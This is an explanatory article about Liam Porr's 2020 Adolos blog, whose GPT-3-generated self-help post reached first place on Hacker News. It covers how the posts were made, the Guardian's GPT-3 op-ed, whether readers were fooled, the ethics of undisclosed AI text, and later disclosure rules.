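# Liam Porr's GPT-3-written blog post at the top of Hacker News (2020)

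## How Liam Porr made the blog and how its origin became known

In July 2020 a self-help post titled "Feeling unproductive? Maybe you should stop overthinking" reached first place on Hacker News, a technology discussion site where users submit links and vote on them. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, had published it under the name Adolos. He wrote the headline and introduction and used GPT-3, a language model from the company OpenAI, to generate the rest. He made this public on 3 August.

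### How GPT-3 turns a prompt into an article

GPT-3 is a program that predicts how a text will continue. The Verge's report on Porr, *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts*, gives a simple example in which the words "truck" and "alarm" are much more likely to follow "fire" than "lucid" or "elvish". OpenAI trained the program to make such predictions on a huge body of web text. What it learned is stored in numerical weights, of which there are 175 billion according to *GPT-3*, a journal column on the model's uses (Dale, 2021). Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion.

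Such a program writes an article one word at a time. It computes how probable each possible next word is, picks one of the likely ones partly by chance, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The text a person supplies at the start is the prompt, and a finished continuation is an output. Because chance affects every word, the same prompt can give a different output each time, and some are much better than others. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote that it took "a few tries to get a good sample" and that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training data. GPT-3 needed fewer tries. Dale cites an estimate by the writer Gwern Branwen, who had to read about 100 pieces of GPT-2's fiction to find one worth showing, but only about five of GPT-3's.

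In 2020, GPT-3 was also not yet a chatbot trained to carry out requests. A user who wanted an essay typed the beginning, and the program continued it.

Manuel Araoz, a programmer from Buenos Aires who had worked mostly on cryptocurrencies, published a prompt of this kind in full on 18 July 2020, a day after he got access to the model. It looked like the top of a page on his website. It had a short biography covering his studies and cryptocurrency work, then the word "Blog", the date, a headline about GPT-3 possibly being the biggest thing since bitcoin, a few tags, and a summary in which he promised to share his early experiments with the model. The last line was "Full text:". An article usually follows those words, and GPT-3 wrote one.

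In that article, a first-person narrator tells an invented story about posting GPT-3's sentences on a bitcoin forum throughout May and getting admiring replies. Much of the story can be traced to the prompt, which included a summary promising experiments and a biography full of references to cryptocurrency. The output also refers to a table and screenshots that do not exist, presumably because articles of this sort tend to have them, and it incorrectly states that OpenAI released GPT-3 as open source. Araoz ran the prompt fewer than ten times, until the style somewhat resembled his own, then tidied the spacing and formatting and added a cover picture. Further down the same page, he told readers that GPT-3 had written the article and showed them the prompt.

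### Why Porr had no access of his own

Araoz could do this because OpenAI had given him access. Most people who wanted to use GPT-3 that summer could not, and the reason goes back to GPT-2. When OpenAI announced that model in February 2019, it withheld the full version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated abuse, spam and phishing. It released a much smaller version instead, then larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, with pauses meant to give people time to study each model and the effects of its release.

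The decision was unpopular. Dale recalls that many critics saw the talk of danger as a way to generate hype, though he thinks the company was fairly serious about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but objected to how it did so, particularly to its hinting at dangers without backing them up. OpenAI did not observe the significant misuse it had feared, and later told a US government agency that this was why it had released the full model.

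With GPT-3, the company instead kept the model on its own machines and sold access through an API, which lets a customer's software send in text and get text back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) reported the opening on 11 June, as a free two-month private beta, meaning a trial for a limited group of users. OpenAI said openly that sales would help pay for research. It also wanted to keep control of the model, since a company can narrow or end access to an API but cannot take back a model it has published. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*, OpenAI called this arrangement "inherently safer" for that reason and threatened to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing (faking grass-roots support). The beta was private because the company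 could not foresee everything that people would do with the model, according to a further passage reprinted in Gilbane's *OpenAI releases API for a general purpose text in text out interface* (2020).

By 22 September, OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications. Porr had also applied and was still waiting when the press wrote about him in August.

### How a post rises on Hacker News

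Hacker News orders its front page by votes and age. Each vote for a submission adds to its points, and the site's software divides the points by a power of the time since someone submitted the link, as Hacker News explains in its own list of frequently asked questions. An outside analysis, *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), worked out a more exact formula:

score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

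The exponent on age is more than twice the exponent on votes, so age eventually outweighs votes. Leaving penalties aside, a story with 50 votes after two hours scores about 1.9, while one with 200 votes after ten hours scores about 0.8. The newer story ranks higher with a quarter of the votes. The numbers in the formula may have changed between 2013 and 2020, but the site itself describes the same principle. A story therefore reaches first place by collecting many votes quickly, and it need not collect the most votes that day. Porr's post ended with only 198 points.

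Luck also plays a part, because a few early votes can put a new link on the front page, where many more people can see and vote for it. Users submitted one story three times within two days. The first two submissions got six votes in total, and the third got 437.

A user's standing on the site does not raise the rank of their submissions, so well-known users had no such advantage over a newcomer like Adolos. Users also cannot downvote stories. A reader who dislikes one can ignore it, flag it for the moderators, or complain in the comments, where other users can downvote the complaint. Moderators, anti-abuse software, and software that demotes overheated discussions can also lower a story's rank.

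### What Porr did

Porr thought that people were treating GPT-3 as a novelty when it could change how people write, and that nobody would believe this without proof. He didn't count Araoz's article as proof because he thought it interested readers only because Araoz had told them where the text came from. Without that, he thought, the generated part was simply bad writing. This seems fair, since readers who learn on the same page that GPT-3 wrote the text are judging a demonstration and will forgive a good deal. Porr wanted to know how GPT-3's text would do with people who took it for an ordinary blog post, so he had to keep its origin quiet, at least for a while.

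Porr first found a PhD student who was already in the private beta. The student agreed to help but would not share his API keys, the codes that identify a user to OpenAI. So Porr wrote a script that gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction, and the student ran the queries. Porr messaged him the prompts and the changes to make to the settings. Such settings control, for example, the length of the output and the randomness of the word choice.

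Porr made every post the same way, according to Hao's report for MIT Technology Review, *A college kid's fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands* (2020). He wrote the headline and introduction, added a photo, and had GPT-3 generate several completed versions. He then picked one and pasted it into a blog on Substack, a newsletter publishing service, with very little editing. Business Insider's *A fake blog written by AI shot to the top* (2020) reports that he submitted the posts to Hacker News and other forums himself. Porr told Hao that "maybe a couple of hours" passed between having the idea and seeing the first post go viral, including the time it took to find the student.

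Porr chose the subject and headline with more care. Business Insider quotes him as saying that GPT-3 was "quite good at making pretty language" and not very good at being logical and rational. He therefore looked for a popular kind of writing that needs little logic, and settled on productivity and self-help. A post on overthinking contains hardly any statements that a reader could check, whereas Araoz's output contained several, some of them false. Porr's post defines overthinking as "trying to come up with ideas that have already been thought through" by others, and recommends creative thinking as the cure. *Manage analysis paralysis while programming*, a programmer's page of notes, preserves some of the advice, which is to think creatively every day and in several forms in order to get stuck less often. A reader may find this thin, but it contains no facts to look up. TechTalks' *An AI-written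 blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020) points out that the posts mostly read like personal experience, which makes inconsistencies easier to hide.

Porr wrote the headlines, modeling them on what was already popular in the genre. This contribution mattered because the Hacker News front page shows a post's title but none of its text.

### From the first post to the press reports

The post topped Hacker News in July, and the disclosure and news stories followed in August. Press accounts don't give the exact day. Business Insider wrote in August that it happened "last month", and TechTalks put it in mid-July. One comment under the post reads "Is GPT-3 the biggest thing since Bitcoin?", a joke on Araoz's headline, so the discussion cannot have ended before 18 July. Porr wrote in his confession of 3 August that he had been promoting the blog for two weeks, so the most likely date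 is Monday, 20 July, give or take a day or two.

After that he posted nearly every day. The blog, called *Nothing but Words* since September, gives exact dates for the later posts (Porr, 2020).

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Araoz publishes his article and its prompt |
| About 20 July | The first Adolos post appears and reaches first place on Hacker News |
| 26 July | "The reading habits of successful people" |
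| 27 July | "What I learned from trying to be too productive" |
| 28 July | "The link between exercise and productivity" |
| 31 July | "What makes a master isn't success, but expecting failure" |
| 1 August | "The struggle of ambitious people" |
| 3 August | "What I would do with GPT-3 if I had no ethics", the final Adolos post; Porr confesses on his personal blog |
| 14 August | MIT Technology Review publishes Hao's report |
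| 17 August | Business Insider retells the story |
| 24 August | TechTalks criticises the coverage |
| 1 September | Porr renames the blog Nothing but Words |

Porr disclosed the origin of the posts twice, in two different tones. The final Adolos post was for his subscribers, and its title treats as a hypothetical what he had in fact been doing for two weeks. The technology magazine Input wrote that he "sort of came clean" there. It was also where he explained the name: Dolos is the Greek god of deception, and Porr had put an A in front. (In Greek that A negates the word, and *adolos* means "guileless". Whether Porr knew this is unclear.)

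Porr confessed plainly on his personal blog. He named GPT-3, described how he had divided the work with it, and gave the figure of 26,000 visitors that several press reports later repeated. He expected some people to be angry at the trick, but argued that OpenAI had opened a private beta precisely so that people could show it new uses, which it could then encourage or watch out for. His argument has some merit, given what OpenAI had said in June about consequences it could not foresee, although the company presumably expected to learn of them from people it had admitted to the beta. Porr ended the post by asking Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for access so that he could stop bothering the PhD student. He was less confident by the time he spoke to MIT Technology Review, and said OpenAI might be upset with him.

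The story got little attention for eleven days, until Hao's report came out. The Verge and Business Insider then covered it, both drawing on her interview with Porr. Porr kept the Substack address and, from September, wrote there under his own name about uses of GPT-3, such as automated advertising copy. The first post of the new series included a note that it was "written by Liam Porr, not GPT-3 (I promise)".

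## How much of the writing was GPT-3's, and what labour it saved

GPT-3 produced most of the words on the Adolos blog, but Porr did much of what people ordinarily call writing. Whether an AI "wrote" the blog depends on how much his contributions mattered, and some mattered more than their length suggests.

### Who did what on the Adolos blog

Porr's headlines attracted readers and also determined what GPT-3 would write about. Hao reports that a few didn't work out, but that the process was easy as long as Porr kept to suitable topics.

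His share of the text itself is harder to measure. He never published his prompts, so nobody else can see where an introduction ends and GPT-3's continuation begins. This has probably led people to quote some of Porr's own sentences as GPT-3's. The first post opens with "In order to get something done, maybe we need to think less." Brody (2021) starts *Could This Robot Actually Be Your Marketing Writer?* with that sentence. Laura Smith, an editor at *California* magazine, quotes it along with the next two to show why people took a robot's post for ordinary self-help. But Porr said that he wrote the introductions, and these are the first sentences of the post.

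Picking one output out of several doesn't take long, but it can change the result a lot. Suppose one output in five is good enough to publish, which is roughly what Branwen found for GPT-3's fiction. Someone who publishes the first output has a 20% chance of a good post. With five outputs to choose from, the chance that at least one is good is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Porr didn't say how many he generated, and self-help is presumably easier than fiction, so the real numbers may be quite different. Still, visitors to the blog saw only the outputs he picked, so they would have overestimated the quality of what GPT-3 usually produced.

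Hao describes every post as "a direct copy-and-paste" from one of the outputs. But in a footnote to his confession, Porr says he left the text as unedited as possible and occasionally changed small things that would have been "dead giveaways", such as simple grammatical errors and a Bob Dylan quotation that GPT-3 had credited to Emerson.

Hao's description is nearly right if judged by the number of words changed. But Porr was testing whether people would notice that a machine had written the posts, and he removed the mistakes he thought most likely to reveal this. It is hard to say how much difference this made. People misattribute quotations, so a reader might have blamed the Emerson error on a careless blogger. Porr also didn't say which posts he had corrected. The evidence supports little more than Brody's claim that a human hadn't written "most of the words".

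### Ben Dickson's doubts

Ben Dickson, who wrote the August 2020 TechTalks article, suspected that Porr might have contributed more than he admitted. He found the overthinking post repetitive, but it stayed on topic and read like the work of a non-professional writer. The other posts he checked were visibly worse. In one, the narrator goes from plateaus in writing new posts to a friend's troubles in Marine boot camp, then to his own time in boot camp, and then to the business world.

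That post also contains the sentence "Since I've started this blog I've overcome one plateau after another." Dickson took this as a sign of human manipulation. GPT-3 had no information about where its text would appear or what Porr had published there before, so Dickson thought Porr would have needed extreme luck to get such a sentence.

The difference in quality is weak evidence that Porr made the overthinking post differently from the others. GPT-3's outputs vary a great deal, and this post got attention because it had done better than the rest. The most successful of several uneven posts will usually look better than the others, even if he made them all the same way.

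The sentence about the blog is more interesting, but GPT-3 could have written it without any information about Adolos. The prompt only had to make a mention of a blog likely, and Porr's introduction may have done that. By Dickson's own account, the post starts with plateaus in writing new posts. If Porr wrote that part, the prompt already described someone who writes posts, and a remark about how things have gone since the narrator started the blog is an obvious continuation. Araoz's prompt had led GPT-3 to invent a personal history in much the same way. Even without such a hint, GPT-3 might have mentioned a blog, because plenty of the web text that OpenAI trained it on must come from bloggers talking about their blogs.

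The sentence is also false, because Adolos was less than two weeks old when its last self-help post came out, which left little time for repeated plateaus. It would be odd for Porr to have added such a claim by hand, but a program could easily produce it when continuing a text that reads like an experienced blogger's. The narrator who takes over his friend's boot camp story looks like GPT-3's work for the same reason.

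None of this proves that the introduction supplied the reference. Dickson said the question could be settled with the prompts, the randomness setting, the response length, and how much of each introduction Porr had written. Someone with access to GPT-3 could then have run the same queries and compared the quality. Porr published none of these details, and the experiment couldn't be run now even if he did, because OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024.

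Dickson also quotes a Hacker News user who suggested that Porr might have written the overthinking article himself and credited GPT-3 to watch the debate. Dickson would neither confirm nor reject such theories. Porr's account seems much more likely, because a hoaxer would have had to write several mediocre posts in GPT-3's style to support one good one. Porr also volunteered the corrections and admitted to the same faults that Dickson found in the text, including lapses in logic, repetition and trouble staying on topic.

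### The Guardian's "entire article"

The division of work is better documented for Porr's next project, an opinion piece that the Guardian published on 8 September 2020 under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" Amana Fontanella-Khan, the opinion editor of Guardian US, commissioned it after reading a bedtime story written by an AI, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020). Porr ran the prompts.

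GPT-3 was given two prompts for the Guardian op-ed. The first was an instruction to write about 500 words, in simple language, on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. The second was an introduction in the voice of an AI, which mentioned a warning by Stephen Hawking and told people not to worry. Accounts differ on who wrote the prompts. The Next Web's *The Guardian's GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) credits both to the newspaper, while Tobitt treats them as the joint work of Fontanella-Khan and Porr.

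Humans wrote the introduction, and part of it ended up in the published piece. Smith quotes a passage that sets out the mission of the "robotic author". Its sentence about Hawking and the three reassuring sentences after it match the introduction almost word for word.

The Guardian's editors combined parts of eight GPT-3 outputs. TechTalks' *The Guardian's GPT-3-written article misleads readers about AI. Here's why* puts the result at a little over 1,100 words, taken from about 4,000. If the outputs were as long as requested, the editors used roughly a quarter of the material.

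| Contribution | Adolos blog | Guardian op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Porr | Fontanella-Khan |
| Headline | Porr | The Guardian |
| Introduction | Porr | The Guardian, perhaps with Porr |
| Outputs generated | Several per post, number unknown | Eight |
| Selection | Porr chose one whole output | Editors took the best parts of all eight |
| Editing | Small corrections | Editors cut lines and paragraphs and changed their order |

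Splicing gives an editor far more control than Porr had over his posts. An editor who must choose one of eight whole essays has only eight possible articles. If each essay has ten paragraphs, and the editor can take each paragraph from any of the eight, there are 8^10 possible articles, or more than a billion. Most would be nonsense, but an editor who looks for the best can get something much better than any single output.

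The Guardian disclosed its method in a note under the article, and critics objected that the note contradicted the headline. Diggit Magazine's *How an 'essay writing robot' is echoing the voice of its creators* calls the claim that a robot wrote the entire article "simply false". The Next Web complained that the newspaper had published neither the eight outputs nor a list of its edits, so nobody could tell whether GPT-3 or the editors deserved most of the credit. It quoted Martin Robbins, a science writer, who compared the method to pasting together lines from a few dozen spam emails and claiming that the spammers had composed *Hamlet*. Charlie Beckett, a media professor at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt that the result was reasonable journalism, but he also wanted to see the raw material and thought it odd that the Guardian mentioned the human involvement only at the end.

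Fontanella-Khan replied that newspapers also edit human writers, bringing out a piece's best arguments before publishing it. She said any one of the eight outputs would have been fine, but she wanted to show the range of styles and arguments. According to the editors' note, the piece took less time to edit than many human op-eds.

This is a fair defense of the article as journalism, since editors do cut and rearrange, sometimes heavily, without removing the writer's name, but it doesn't justify the headline. Dickson pointed out that no publication had ever asked him for eight versions of an article to pick the best parts from. The piece also invited people to judge what GPT-3 could do, and for that purpose the discarded three quarters matter as much as the rest. Janelle Shane, a research scientist with access to GPT-3, generated 12 similar essays, and most of the text did not seem especially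 human. If one output would have been fine, the Guardian could have answered most of its critics by printing one.

Allison Parrish, a poet and programmer, told Smith that crediting the Guardian op-ed to AI was like crediting the pyramids to the Pharaoh, because people had built the program and stitched its outputs together. Albert Fox Cahn argued in a follow-up piece for the Guardian that GPT-3 was "useless without human inputs and edits". That was close to true of the op-ed but less true of the Adolos posts, where the human input was a headline, an introduction and a few corrections, and GPT-3 wrote the body of each post in one piece. Porr's blog is therefore better evidence than the op-ed of how much connected prose GPT-3 could produce.

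### What Porr thought it would save

Porr was more interested in the time GPT-3 saved than in authorship. He wrote in his confession that he could produce five headlines and introductions in an hour and publish all five posts in a day, and that GPT-3 had made him more than five times as fast at writing self-help. He used this speedup to estimate what a media company might save, with BuzzFeed as his example.

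Porr guessed that BuzzFeed had 400 writers and that half of them could benefit from GPT-3. To be conservative, he assumed that those 200 would become 50% more productive. The same output would then need 200 ÷ 1.5, or about 133 writers. Glassdoor, a jobs site, gave him an average salary of $42,000, so doing without the other 67 writers would save BuzzFeed about $2.8 million a year, which he rounded to $3 million.

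The calculation has a simple general form:

saving = writers who benefit × p ÷ (1 + p) × salary

Here p is the gain in productivity, so a gain of 50% cuts the staff needed by a third. At Porr's own fivefold speed, p would be 4 and the saving would be $6.7 million. The saving could not exceed $8.4 million, the total pay of the 200 writers.

The number of writers was a guess, and the estimated saving is proportional to it. By the time Porr spoke to Smith in 2021, he was assuming 700 writers but still put the saving at more than $3 million. With the salary in his earlier estimate, it would be $4.9 million. He also left out OpenAI's charges, which would lower the saving, and the cost of employing someone beyond their salary, which would raise it.

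The 50% figure looks reasonable in hindsight, at least for short pieces. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, gave professionals writing tasks such as press releases and short reports. Those who could use ChatGPT, OpenAI's later chatbot, took 40% less time, equivalent to producing 67% more per hour, and evaluators rated their work higher. But these tasks took less than an hour and needed no interviews or research. Porr himself expected smaller gains in factual reporting.

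Porr's weakest premise was that revenue depends on the number of articles, so that a company publishing as much as before would earn as much as before. A reader of his confession pointed out that if one company can publish five times as much, so can its competitors, and all those pages compete for people who already have too much to read. Advertising income per article would fall. If the number of articles grew fivefold while total advertising stayed the same, the average article would earn a fifth as much, and BuzzFeed would earn less from the same output while saving on salaries.

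The same reader doubted that people would pay for text that took five minutes of human work, because they are partly paying for the writer's labor and a bond with the writer. That is more speculative than the point about competition, which seems right because publishers don't keep a saving for long when all of them can make it.

### How the forecasts have fared

Porr soon turned to advertising and marketing text, which doesn't have to attract readers for its own sake. On 8 September 2020, the day the Guardian op-ed appeared, he published a post on automated copywriting that promised a "huge advantage" to those who adopted it first. He was right that a market existed. Marketing Brew (2021) reported that within a year, companies such as Copy.ai, Jarvis and Copysmith had built products on GPT-3. Jarvis's founder told Brody that the model "gets you 80 percent there", which leaves the customer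 to do the rest, much as Porr did. By October 2020, though, Porr was recommending "text digestion", the use of language software to read and condense text, which he said was much better than generating it.

He also expected old media companies to adopt GPT-3 slowly because their staff would resist, and "fast and lean" competitors to overtake them with a few writers who knew how to use it. BuzzFeed was less reluctant than he thought, and announced in January 2023 that it would use OpenAI's technology for its quizzes. Lean competitors have proved possible, though in a rather degraded form. In June 2024 a journalist at 404 Media described an automated news site he had set up for $365.63, which published 53 articles in one day without his help by rewriting other people's reporting.

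Porr also told Hao that he expected a flood of mediocre blog content that would make online writing much less valuable. The flood has largely arrived. In *Delving into*, Spennemann (2025) estimated from the frequency of words that ChatGPT favors that at least 30%, and probably closer to 40%, of the text on active web pages came from AI. The method is rough because people also pick up such words from what they read. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a more careful statistical model and found lower shares in the kinds of text they studied. By late 2024, AI accounted for up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases and just under 10% in small firms' job postings.

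A detector classified about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated, as Russell and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Use in American Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven, and Rarely Disclosed*. The share was higher in small local papers. At three national newspapers, opinion pieces were 6.4 times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. The researchers checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found that only five disclosed the use of AI. Despite the faults in its note, the Guardian told readers more about its use of AI than most newspapers now do.

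These studies measure how much AI text there is, but give little evidence about whether it is mediocre or whether anyone reads it. The market for paid writing gives some indication of whether online writing has lost its value, which these studies don't show. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) compared job postings on a large freelancing platform before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Demand for skills that AI could replace, including writing and translation, fell to 20% to 50% below the level expected from earlier trends. Jobs lasting one to three weeks fell the most.

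Porr was more optimistic about good writers. He told Smith that AI would take over the mediocre but necessary work and "raise the bar for content", so that people would expect more of a human author. He thought it would become easier to publish but harder to make a living as a writer. The fall in demand gives some support to his prediction about making a living, but if he was right about the bar, the best freelancers should have suffered least. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that monthly earnings fell by about 5% for freelancers in the occupations that ChatGPT affected most, and that a record of good work gave them no protection. There were signs that the top freelancers lost more than the others. Both freelance studies cover only the early period after ChatGPT's release, and customers may yet learn to pay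 extra for better human writing.

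## Whether Hacker News readers were fooled

Porr probably fooled most people who opened the overthinking post, in the sense that they assumed a person had written it. But the figures usually cited as proof are poor evidence, and at least three commenters guessed that an AI had written the post.

Readers were fooled if they believed that a person wrote the post. Clicking on it, voting for it, commenting on it or enjoying it doesn't show that they believed this. A reader could do all of these while suspecting that a machine wrote the post, or none of them while being sure that a person did.

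### Votes, visitors and subscribers

A popular argument holds that GPT-3 must have fooled readers, because the post ranked first, 26,000 people visited the blog and almost nobody objected. The Loop's *College kid uses AI to create fake blog* (2020), a short comment on MIT Technology Review's story, went further and called AI content "indistinguishable from the human created", at least for people who don't look too hard. That exception covers most readers of a self-help post, since hardly anyone reads one closely.

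The post received 198 points and 71 comments, in which Ben Dickson of TechTalks counted 22 separate threads. Porr reported more than 26,000 visitors and about 60 subscribers, so about 0.23% of visitors subscribed. The visitor figure covers the whole blog, and it is unclear how long it took to reach. Porr gave it when he confessed to two weeks of promotion, but TechTalks reported that the blog reached it in one week. TechTalks also described the figure as views, and one visitor can generate several views.

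Reaching first place shows that the link attracted votes quickly. Even if every voter had visited the blog, they would make up less than 1% of its visitors. Voters also didn't need to read the post, because the front page displayed Porr's headline, and some people vote for a link to keep a good discussion going. Porr told Hao that he had used three accounts to submit and upvote his posts. A Hacker News administrator said that this doesn't work and credited the clickbait headlines instead. Two extra votes are a small share of 198, though they would have counted for more in the first few minutes.

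The visits are even weaker evidence, because people click before they read. In July 2020 nearly everyone who clicked on a blog post would have expected a human author, whatever the text was like. A visitor who stopped reading after the first few sentences had read only the introduction, which Porr wrote himself.

Subscribing is better evidence that people liked the blog, since subscribers asked for more of it. But few people subscribed, and the later posts did poorly. In the archive of Porr's blog, the five self-help posts from 26 July to 1 August have 16 likes in total. The post in which he revealed the trick has 17, although some may have come from readers who arrived after the press reports.

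Dickson wanted to know how the visits were spread across the posts, how many people returned, and how many left after seeing a single page. He suspected that nearly all the traffic came from the one successful post. When he searched Twitter for mid-July links to the blog, he found mostly bots that share whatever is popular on Hacker News. Porr has not published the statistics that would show whether Dickson was right.

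### What the commenters wrote

Most of the comments aren't about the post. People describe getting more done when they are tired, putting work off until they fear the deadline, or eating a spoonful of ice cream to break a chain of thought. One commenter recommends a system for scheduling tasks and mentions not having read the post yet. Others may not have read it either, but Hacker News discourages users from asking each other whether they have read an article.

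Some commenters who had read the post made fun of it. One quoted its advice to "just do it" to get into the habit of creative thinking, and added "Such actionable advice! Much wow!" Two people then seriously defended the advice, one with the example of writing a slow program first and speeding it up later. Another commenter was amused that the author had been thinking about overthinking and so decided to write an article about it.

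A few commenters argued with the post as they would with any other. One summarized its advice as avoiding thoughts that other people have already had, and objected that you would have to know everything others had worked out, or you would keep rediscovering it. Another disagreed with the post's description of creative thinking as the use of logic and reason, saying that intuition also plays a part. Dickson found only one thread that simply approved of the article, presumably the one in which a reader said it "neatly sums up" something they had been thinking about for a while.

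These comments are weak evidence of whether their writers believed in a human author, since people could have raised the same objections to a text they knew came from GPT-3. Another commenter was clearly picturing a person behind the Adolos post, and gave a shrewd account of how bad self-help comes about. The commenter suspected that people who write such posts are generally productive, and that when they run into a small problem, they stop thinking about it and get back to work. They then write a blog post recommending this to people with more serious difficulties, who are baffled by it.

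### How many readers suspected GPT-3

In his confession, Porr first says that only one person had noticed, then admits that this was a lie. One person had contacted him to ask whether GPT-3 was writing the articles, and a few Hacker News commenters had also guessed it. Hao's report puts the number of people who noticed at three or four.

Five comments in the Hacker News discussion mention GPT-3. In three, the commenter says fairly directly that GPT-3 wrote the post, although one allows for a "human equivalent". A fourth, "Nice try GPT-3", may be aimed at the post or at another commenter, and the fifth is the joke about bitcoin. Hao's figure is therefore about right for the discussion, and Porr's "one person" is right only for private messages.

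Three or four of the 26,000 visitors voiced suspicion in comments, but there was only one comment of any kind for every 366 visitors. If suspicious readers were as likely to comment as everyone else, four suspicious comments would represent roughly 1,500 suspicious visitors, or about 6% of the total. The real share could be much higher, because someone who recognizes machine-written text may just close the page, as Dickson pointed out, especially on an anonymous blog that is a few days old. It could also be much lower, because people who think they have caught GPT-3 may be unusually keen to announce it.

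Commenters also had a reason to keep quiet about suspicions that GPT-3 wrote the post, because other users punished people for voicing them. In the best-known accusation, which Business Insider quotes, a commenter wrote "This is either something written by GPT-3, or the human equivalent" and called the post pure regurgitation. Other users downvoted the comment. One replied that it "punches below the belt" and wasn't acceptable in such a community, and told the commenter to be civil and give reasons.

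Porr understandably enjoyed this. The person who wrote the rebuke seems to have believed a human wrote the post, since a program has no feelings to hurt. The downvotes are harder to interpret. Under Hacker News's guidelines, users should be kind, assume good faith, and avoid shallow dismissals, "especially of other people's work", so a reader who suspected GPT-3 could still have downvoted the comment for its tone.

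Such accusations were also a familiar insult. Daniel Gackle, who moderates the site as dang, wrote in August 2020 that people had long mocked each other's comments as the work of a Markov chain, a much older and cruder kind of text generator. He expected undisclosed GPT-3 comments to make readers more demanding, which he thought would be good for the site, but also to make them accuse each other more often. Many readers in July may have taken the remark about GPT-3 as a new version of this insult.

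### The press coverage and Dickson's objections

MIT Technology Review's story has circulated under two headlines. One, that the blog reached number one on Hacker News, is accurate. The other, that it "fooled tens of thousands", counts every visitor as fooled, including those who left at once and those who guessed that an AI had written it.

Business Insider made a similar leap when it reported that "people who thought it was real" had voted the post to the top. It also wrote that subscribers believed Porr had written the posts himself, which can't be quite right, because the blog carried the name Adolos. Subscribers may well have believed that a person wrote them, but the article quotes no subscriber. The Verge's report, *A college student used GPT-3 to write fake blog posts*, was more careful and distinguished the one person who contacted Porr from the several commenters who guessed that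 the post was machine-written. Its writer said she would like to think she could spot such a text, but conceded that it might pass as content marketing.

Dickson's main criticism was that these reports treated popularity as proof of deception. He thought the community had voted for an interesting topic and a human-written headline, and that the comments were better than the article. The discussion supports him. The comments show very little sign that anyone enjoyed the writing, which seriously weakens Porr's claim that people "enjoyed the writing so much" that they voted it above dozens of human-written articles.

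If commenters ignored the article in order to discuss its topic, that is less of a problem for the claim that they were fooled, because they may still have assumed that a person wrote it. One of Dickson's own arguments even supports that claim. He suggested that many readers of a post on creative thinking wouldn't have known about GPT-3. If so, they had no reason to suspect it and were easier to fool. But his suggestion seems doubtful for Hacker News that summer, when dang was writing of an "infatuation" with the model.

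Dickson also objected to the word "fake", which every headline he looked at applied to the blog, and would have preferred "AI-generated". Porr wasn't spreading misinformation or trying to sway public opinion, and pen names are normal among bloggers. Dickson contrasted the blog with the Macedonian sites that posed as American news outlets and published false stories before an election.

That term is more precise, but "fake" has some basis. A pen name hides who had an experience, while readers still expect that somebody had it. Nobody had the experiences described on the Adolos blog, such as attending Marine boot camp or having "been thinking about this lately." The self-help advice was no worse for being generated, but the personal history that made it seem to come from experience was invented.

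### Whether Porr should have told his readers

Porr argued that OpenAI's beta existed to reveal new uses. That may satisfy OpenAI, but it doesn't justify testing readers who hadn't joined the beta and didn't know they were part of a test.

Most readers only wasted a few minutes, but some had more at stake. One commenter was "currently crushed by lack of productivity", described the fear that came with every attempt to catch up, and tried to work out whom the advice was meant for. Other users replied with sensible suggestions, so this person may have benefited from the discussion, but not from the post. The commenters who correctly guessed that an AI had written the post had a more definite grievance, because they were downvoted for saying so while Porr, who could have confirmed it, kept quiet. He wrote that he "felt a little bad" about this but still found it funny.

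Psychologists also deceive their subjects, but usually with an ethics committee's approval and an explanation afterwards. Porr did explain, to his subscribers and on his personal blog, but most visitors weren't subscribers and would have learned the truth only by chance. He needed secrecy at first, but much less once the first post had reached the top of Hacker News. He could have confessed in the same discussion the next day and given up little except publishing five more posts, which few people liked.

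Someone soon repeated the trick with a newer model. *Content authored by ChatGPT front pages*, a post on the programming blog brandur.org, describes an article about the creator economy that reached the Hacker News front page and started a healthy discussion. A reader then remarked that the prose was stilted and repetitive, another ran it through a detector, and the poster admitted using ChatGPT and saw no problem with it. The blogger objected, describing the poster as untroubled by "anything so inconvenient as a personal moral framework".

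Hacker News users have since explained more exactly what bothers them about AI-generated articles. In July 2026 the user levkk posted *Add flag for AI-generated articles*, asking for a label that would let people skip them. The request got 1,102 points, more than five times as many as Porr's post. One person who replied had reviewed hundreds of AI-generated documents at work and said it was impossible to give feedback on them. A gap in the argument may mean that the author doesn't understand the subject or just didn't check the program's work, and there might be nobody who can elaborate on a surprising idea. The commenter who raised two problems with the Adolos advice was unknowingly in this position, since nobody held the view they were arguing against.

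Others were less bothered. One suggested pasting the article into an AI system and asking it the questions, which would be faster than waiting for a blogger to reply. This works for questions about the subject, but it can't reveal why an author left something out if the author never considered it.

### Whether such a post would need a label today

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text published to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. Text is exempt if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization takes responsibility for it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that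 an amendment that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act but not this one.

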